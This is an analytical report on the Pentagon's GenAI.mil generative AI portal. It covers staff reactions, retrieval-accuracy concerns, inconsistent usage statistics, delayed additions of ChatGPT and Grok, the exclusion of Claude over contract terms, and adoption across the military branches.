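A little over a week after the launch, DefenseScoop published interviews with current and former defense personnel about GenAI.mil. Most asked for anonymity because they had no permission to speak to the press. The article quotes only a handful of people, so it indicates the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

A defense official said of GenAI.mil, "People are furious that it brings less capability than NIPRGPT." The published remarks do not list the missing features. The official also thought that Ask Sage and the Army's CamoGPT were more secure than GenAI.mil and could do more.

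A defense official who had followed the department's language models for several years feared lock-in and called the portal "a collection of stovepiped commercial products", meaning that the products are separate and work done in one does not carry over to another. This is one of the two harshest judgments, and it is unclear whether both came from the same official.

A senior Army official was much happier with Gemini. He found that it wrote more naturally than some earlier models and called it "one of the better, if not the best" that staff had received. Both he and the critics could be right, since the critics were mostly judging the service around the model. Gemini could write better than the models in NIPRGPT while the portal gave people fewer ways to organize their documents.

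An infantry corporal who had previously used only public chatbots wrote standard operating procedures for his company with GenAI.mil. He drafted an outline and told the model what to include, and it covered points he had not considered. He said the work had earned him a lot of praise, but warned that users had to check everything. A reservist found its 60-day training plans acceptable, but they lacked military terminology and contained some generic "AI slop".

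The only person DefenseScoop identified as Air Force, a senior enlisted leader in a line unit, decided not to use the portal. He wanted training on which tasks it was for and how to do them. Despite Hegseth's order, he said, "I don't feel forced to use it." He did not say whether he had used NIPRGPT.

Several people asked where their requests went, who could read them, and whether companies would train models on them. The Pentagon office in charge of GenAI.mil did not answer DefenseScoop's detailed questions. A later article, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), reported that data entered in the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT stays within its own environment and that OpenAI does not train on it.

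### The complaint about web content

The most technical criticism concerned the documents GenAI.mil searched for RAG. Answer quality depends heavily on where the retrieved passages come from. Users of the military's earlier tools built their own document sets or shared them with particular groups. A defense official told DefenseScoop that this worked well because users could choose accurate documents that suited their purpose.

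The official said GenAI.mil appeared to add its own collection of saved web content, switched on by default. If a maintenance officer uploads the current inspection manual and asks how often to check a part, a system that searches only the manual may misread it but can't confuse it with another document. A system that also searches saved web pages may retrieve an older edition with a different interval and use that in its answer.

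The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". Users could turn the setting off, but nobody had trained them to look for it, and beginners would not understand why it mattered. A Google representative replied that GenAI.mil used "multimodal" RAG, which handles text and other material such as images. The representative sent a link to a document on how the company curates its index but did not answer DefenseScoop's specific questions.

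The War Department had presented the connection to Google Search as protection against hallucinations. That is reasonable for general questions, where a model without sources would have to rely on its training, but less so when a single official document determines the answer. The official overstated the case, since Google reportedly marks the web material it uses with citations that a careful reader can check. But the default setting matters most to people who don't know it exists, and Hegseth had just told many beginners to start using the tool.

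### How many people used it

GenAI.mil grew fastest at the start. It passed one million users in two months (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*) and had almost 1.7 million by the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

How often these people used it is less clear. In June Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the portal, said one and a half million people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). In September his deputy James Mazol put the number of near-daily users at about half a million (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, 2026). That same week the Pentagon's top AI officer gave a weekly figure of more than two million users (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million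 users in one week*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 1.1 million | Unique users since launch | DefenseScoop |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | Daily users, in Michael's words | DefenseScoop |
| 26 June | More than 1.6 million | Everyone who had ever used it | CDAO |
| Start of July | Almost 1.7 million | Users, probably since launch | Kelley |
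| 22 September | 1.7 million | Everyone who had ever used it | Harper |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | People who use it nearly every day | Harper |
| Late September | More than 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

Michael's 1.5 million was almost certainly a count of everyone who had ever used the portal. It fits the series of cumulative totals, and the reported traffic is too low for that many daily users. In May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), citing a post by Michael's office, reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, or about 44 per person in more than five months. If 1.5 million people had each typed one prompt every working day, they would have reached 57 million in less than eight weeks.

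The starting point of 80,000 users is also doubtful. Michael said in June that there had been 80,000 AI users in December. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* took this as GenAI.mil's own total at launch and credited the later growth to Gemini's arrival, although the portal had opened with Gemini. Mazol used the same number for all generative AI users in the department when the second Trump administration began in January 2025.

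None of these versions fits well with NIPRGPT's record. C4ISRNET reported that NIPRGPT alone had 80,000 users by September 2024, and it had more than 700,000 by the time it closed. The 80,000 may be an old NIPRGPT figure that officials kept repeating. Either way, it makes the growth under GenAI.mil look much larger than it was.

The two September totals also conflict, because a service cannot have more users in one week than it has had since it opened. Mazol's 1.7 million was the same as the figure from early July, so it may have been out of date. New models had arrived three weeks earlier and could have brought in more people. Or the weekly figure may have counted something other than individual people, such as separate accounts on each model.

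### Use under orders

People used NIPRGPT by choice, but Hegseth had told the whole workforce to use GenAI.mil, and Air Force staff had just lost the alternative they knew. Jacob Glassman, a senior official in Michael's office, said in April that staff were "pressurized to use it" and that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into the portal (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026)). A high user count under these conditions mostly shows that the order reached people and that they could log in, since it includes people who tried the portal once to satisfy a supervisor as well as people who depend on it.

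The half-million near-daily users are better evidence, since few people would keep returning to a tool that was no help. But Hegseth had asked for daily use, so some of this use may also be compliance.

The agent figures also call for caution. An agent here is a version of the chatbot set up for a particular task, such as drafting a report on a training exercise. Glassman said in late April that staff had built 100,000 of them in about two weeks. A month later CDO Magazine reported 870,000 agent sessions, an average of fewer than nine for each of those agents. People probably tried many of them a few times and then stopped.

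### Time saved and accuracy

Officials have mainly used anecdotes to support their claims about saved time. Michael described an employee who loads source papers into GenAI.mil and gets a draft of an annual report to Congress, which cuts the staff time from 200 hours to five. He did not name the report or say whether the five hours included checking the draft, and he may have meant the numbers only as an illustration.

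Glassman's example was also a report to Congress. The responsible team had lost people, so he told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best. About a week later, they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. This suggests that the tool can help an understaffed office, but the team was judging its own work, and Glassman did not identify the report either. In June, the CDAO made a broader claim, that users were "cutting many tasks from months to days", but gave no example.

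The Next Web reported that, as of June, the Pentagon had not published error rates or any internal review of answer quality. It argued that the risk was fairly low for job descriptions and draft reports, where a human reviewer can catch a wrong statistic. That depends on the reviewer having time to check, which short-staffed offices lack. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* pointed out that the portal's IL5 approval doesn't indicate which model is more accurate.

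Training improved slowly. Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up, about 3 percent of the users he claimed, and that there was still a waitlist.

In an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the CDAO to develop measures of both use and "mission impact", and said that decisions on funding and on retiring tools would rest mainly on them (Department of War (2026)). But in April Glassman did not expect "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains. He compared the task to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with computers and Microsoft Word. He has a point about the difficulty, but it creates a problem for Hegseth's plan, because decisions about which tools to keep could end up resting on user counts, which are easy to collect.

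### The other models arrive late

At launch, a panel on GenAI.mil suggested that Grok, ChatGPT and Claude were coming soon, but for nearly nine months Gemini was the only one of the four available there.

On 9 February the Pentagon announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, as did OpenAI in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Later that month a senior official promised several new models "very, very soon" (MeriTalk's *DOD Surpasses 1.1M AI Users, Preps New Model Rollouts* (2026)). By June the target for ChatGPT was early July (Kelley and Konkel's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026)). ChatGPT became available on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement.

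The Pentagon launched Grok for Government on the same day. Some earlier accounts had treated Grok as already available. For example, Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, listed xAI's tools among the portal's additions in July. The confusion probably began with the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, which came out soon after GenAI.mil opened and announced only an agreement that cleared the way for the product.

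These delays look bad beside Hegseth's January memo, in which he told the CDAO to set up a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The memo is often summarized as a 30-day rule for new models, but its wording is narrower. The 30 days start when a company releases a model to the public, so the 203-day wait for ChatGPT was not in itself a violation. Judging whether the Pentagon met the target would require knowing which model ChatGPT Mil ran at launch and when OpenAI had released it.

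The Pentagon fell short of the memo's purpose, however. Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old", but its staff had no OpenAI model on GenAI.mil until 31 August. Security checks may have been part of the reason. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that developers had to make a version of ChatGPT that could handle CUI, and that this work began only in February. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in the summer that an Authority to Operate could take up to two years, long enough for a model to become outdated before anyone used it. His office was testing AI agents to do some of the paperwork.

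Once the models arrived, users could choose among them. An unnamed defense official told Nextgov/FCW that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. ChatGPT Mil offers files, projects and custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users adapt to a repeated task, such as filling in travel forms. Projects and files may replace some of what people lost with their NIPRGPT workspaces, though they arrived eight months after those workspaces closed. Grok lets users select reasoning modes and reuse "playbooks", according to eWeek.

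Using three suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on Google but does not fully resolve the fear of lock-in raised in December. Staff had built their agents with a Gemini tool and would probably have to rebuild them to use another company's model. A Pentagon official said the department would keep building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock" (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Hegseth's memo also required AI systems to have interchangeable parts. Neither statement covers how a user would move an agent or a set of prompts from one product to another.

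Computing power had been scarce at AFRL, and it was a concern for the replacement too. Mazol said in September that the Pentagon would extend the newest models to its secret and top-secret networks. At the same conference, Stanley said the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", and wanted people to use models no larger than their tasks required. The Pentagon had asked for nearly $30 billion for fiscal 2027 to buy AI supercomputers and modernize the infrastructure that supports them.

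### Why Claude was missing

Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. Vincent reported that the Pentagon insisted on being free to use any AI it bought for whatever its leaders considered "lawful purposes". Hegseth had already made this policy in his January memo, calling for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language in AI contracts within 180 days.

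The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who sets limits beyond those in the law. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not be able to forbid something that Congress and the courts allow. Anthropic wanted firm guarantees against two uses it considered unacceptable, even if a future government found them lawful. The dispute kept Claude off GenAI.mil, although neither use has much to do with drafting memos on an unclassified network.

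In early 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from all national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal district judge ruled that the designation and the department's actions against the company were "illegal and baseless". Such a ruling does not by itself oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms. About a month later, Harper listed only Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on the portal.

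Some Air Force users may have lost Claude when NIPRGPT closed, if Air & Space Forces Magazine was right that NIPRGPT included a version of it. They would probably have lost access before long even if NIPRGPT had stayed open, because the Pentagon's removal order would presumably have applied there too.

### What the other services did

By early February 2026, five of the six military branches had adopted GenAI.mil as their main AI platform, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop. Not all of them gave up their other tools.

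The Marine Corps made a choice similar to the Air Force's, announcing in January that GenAI.mil was its preferred service and moving away from older products. The Navy used the strongest language, calling GenAI.mil "the mandated platform" for all users in its department.

The Army gave its staff access to GenAI.mil but kept two tools of its own, CamoGPT and the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace. CamoGPT, which the Army's AI Integration Center began developing in 2024, became popular while there was no Army-wide alternative. After the Workspace opened in 2025, CamoGPT went back to being a research tool, used mainly to test agents and other new features before the Army offers them more widely. The Workspace gave staff more than 23 commercial models, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop in January, when GenAI.mil still had only Gemini. Unlike Air Force officers who had relied on NIPRGPT, Army officers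 could therefore compare the new portal with familiar tools and go back to them if it fell short.

The Pentagon's count of adopters did not include the Coast Guard, the sixth branch, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. The Coast Guard kept developing its own chatbot, Ask Hamilton, although its staff could reportedly access GenAI.mil from their work computers.

GenAI.mil was therefore not the military's only approved AI platform, at least in early 2026, although some descriptions say it was. The CDAO calls it the department's "official enterprise" platform, which means it is the standard choice for the whole organization but not necessarily the only one. In the memo that closed NIPRGPT, the Air Force told users they could move to GenAI.mil or another approved system.
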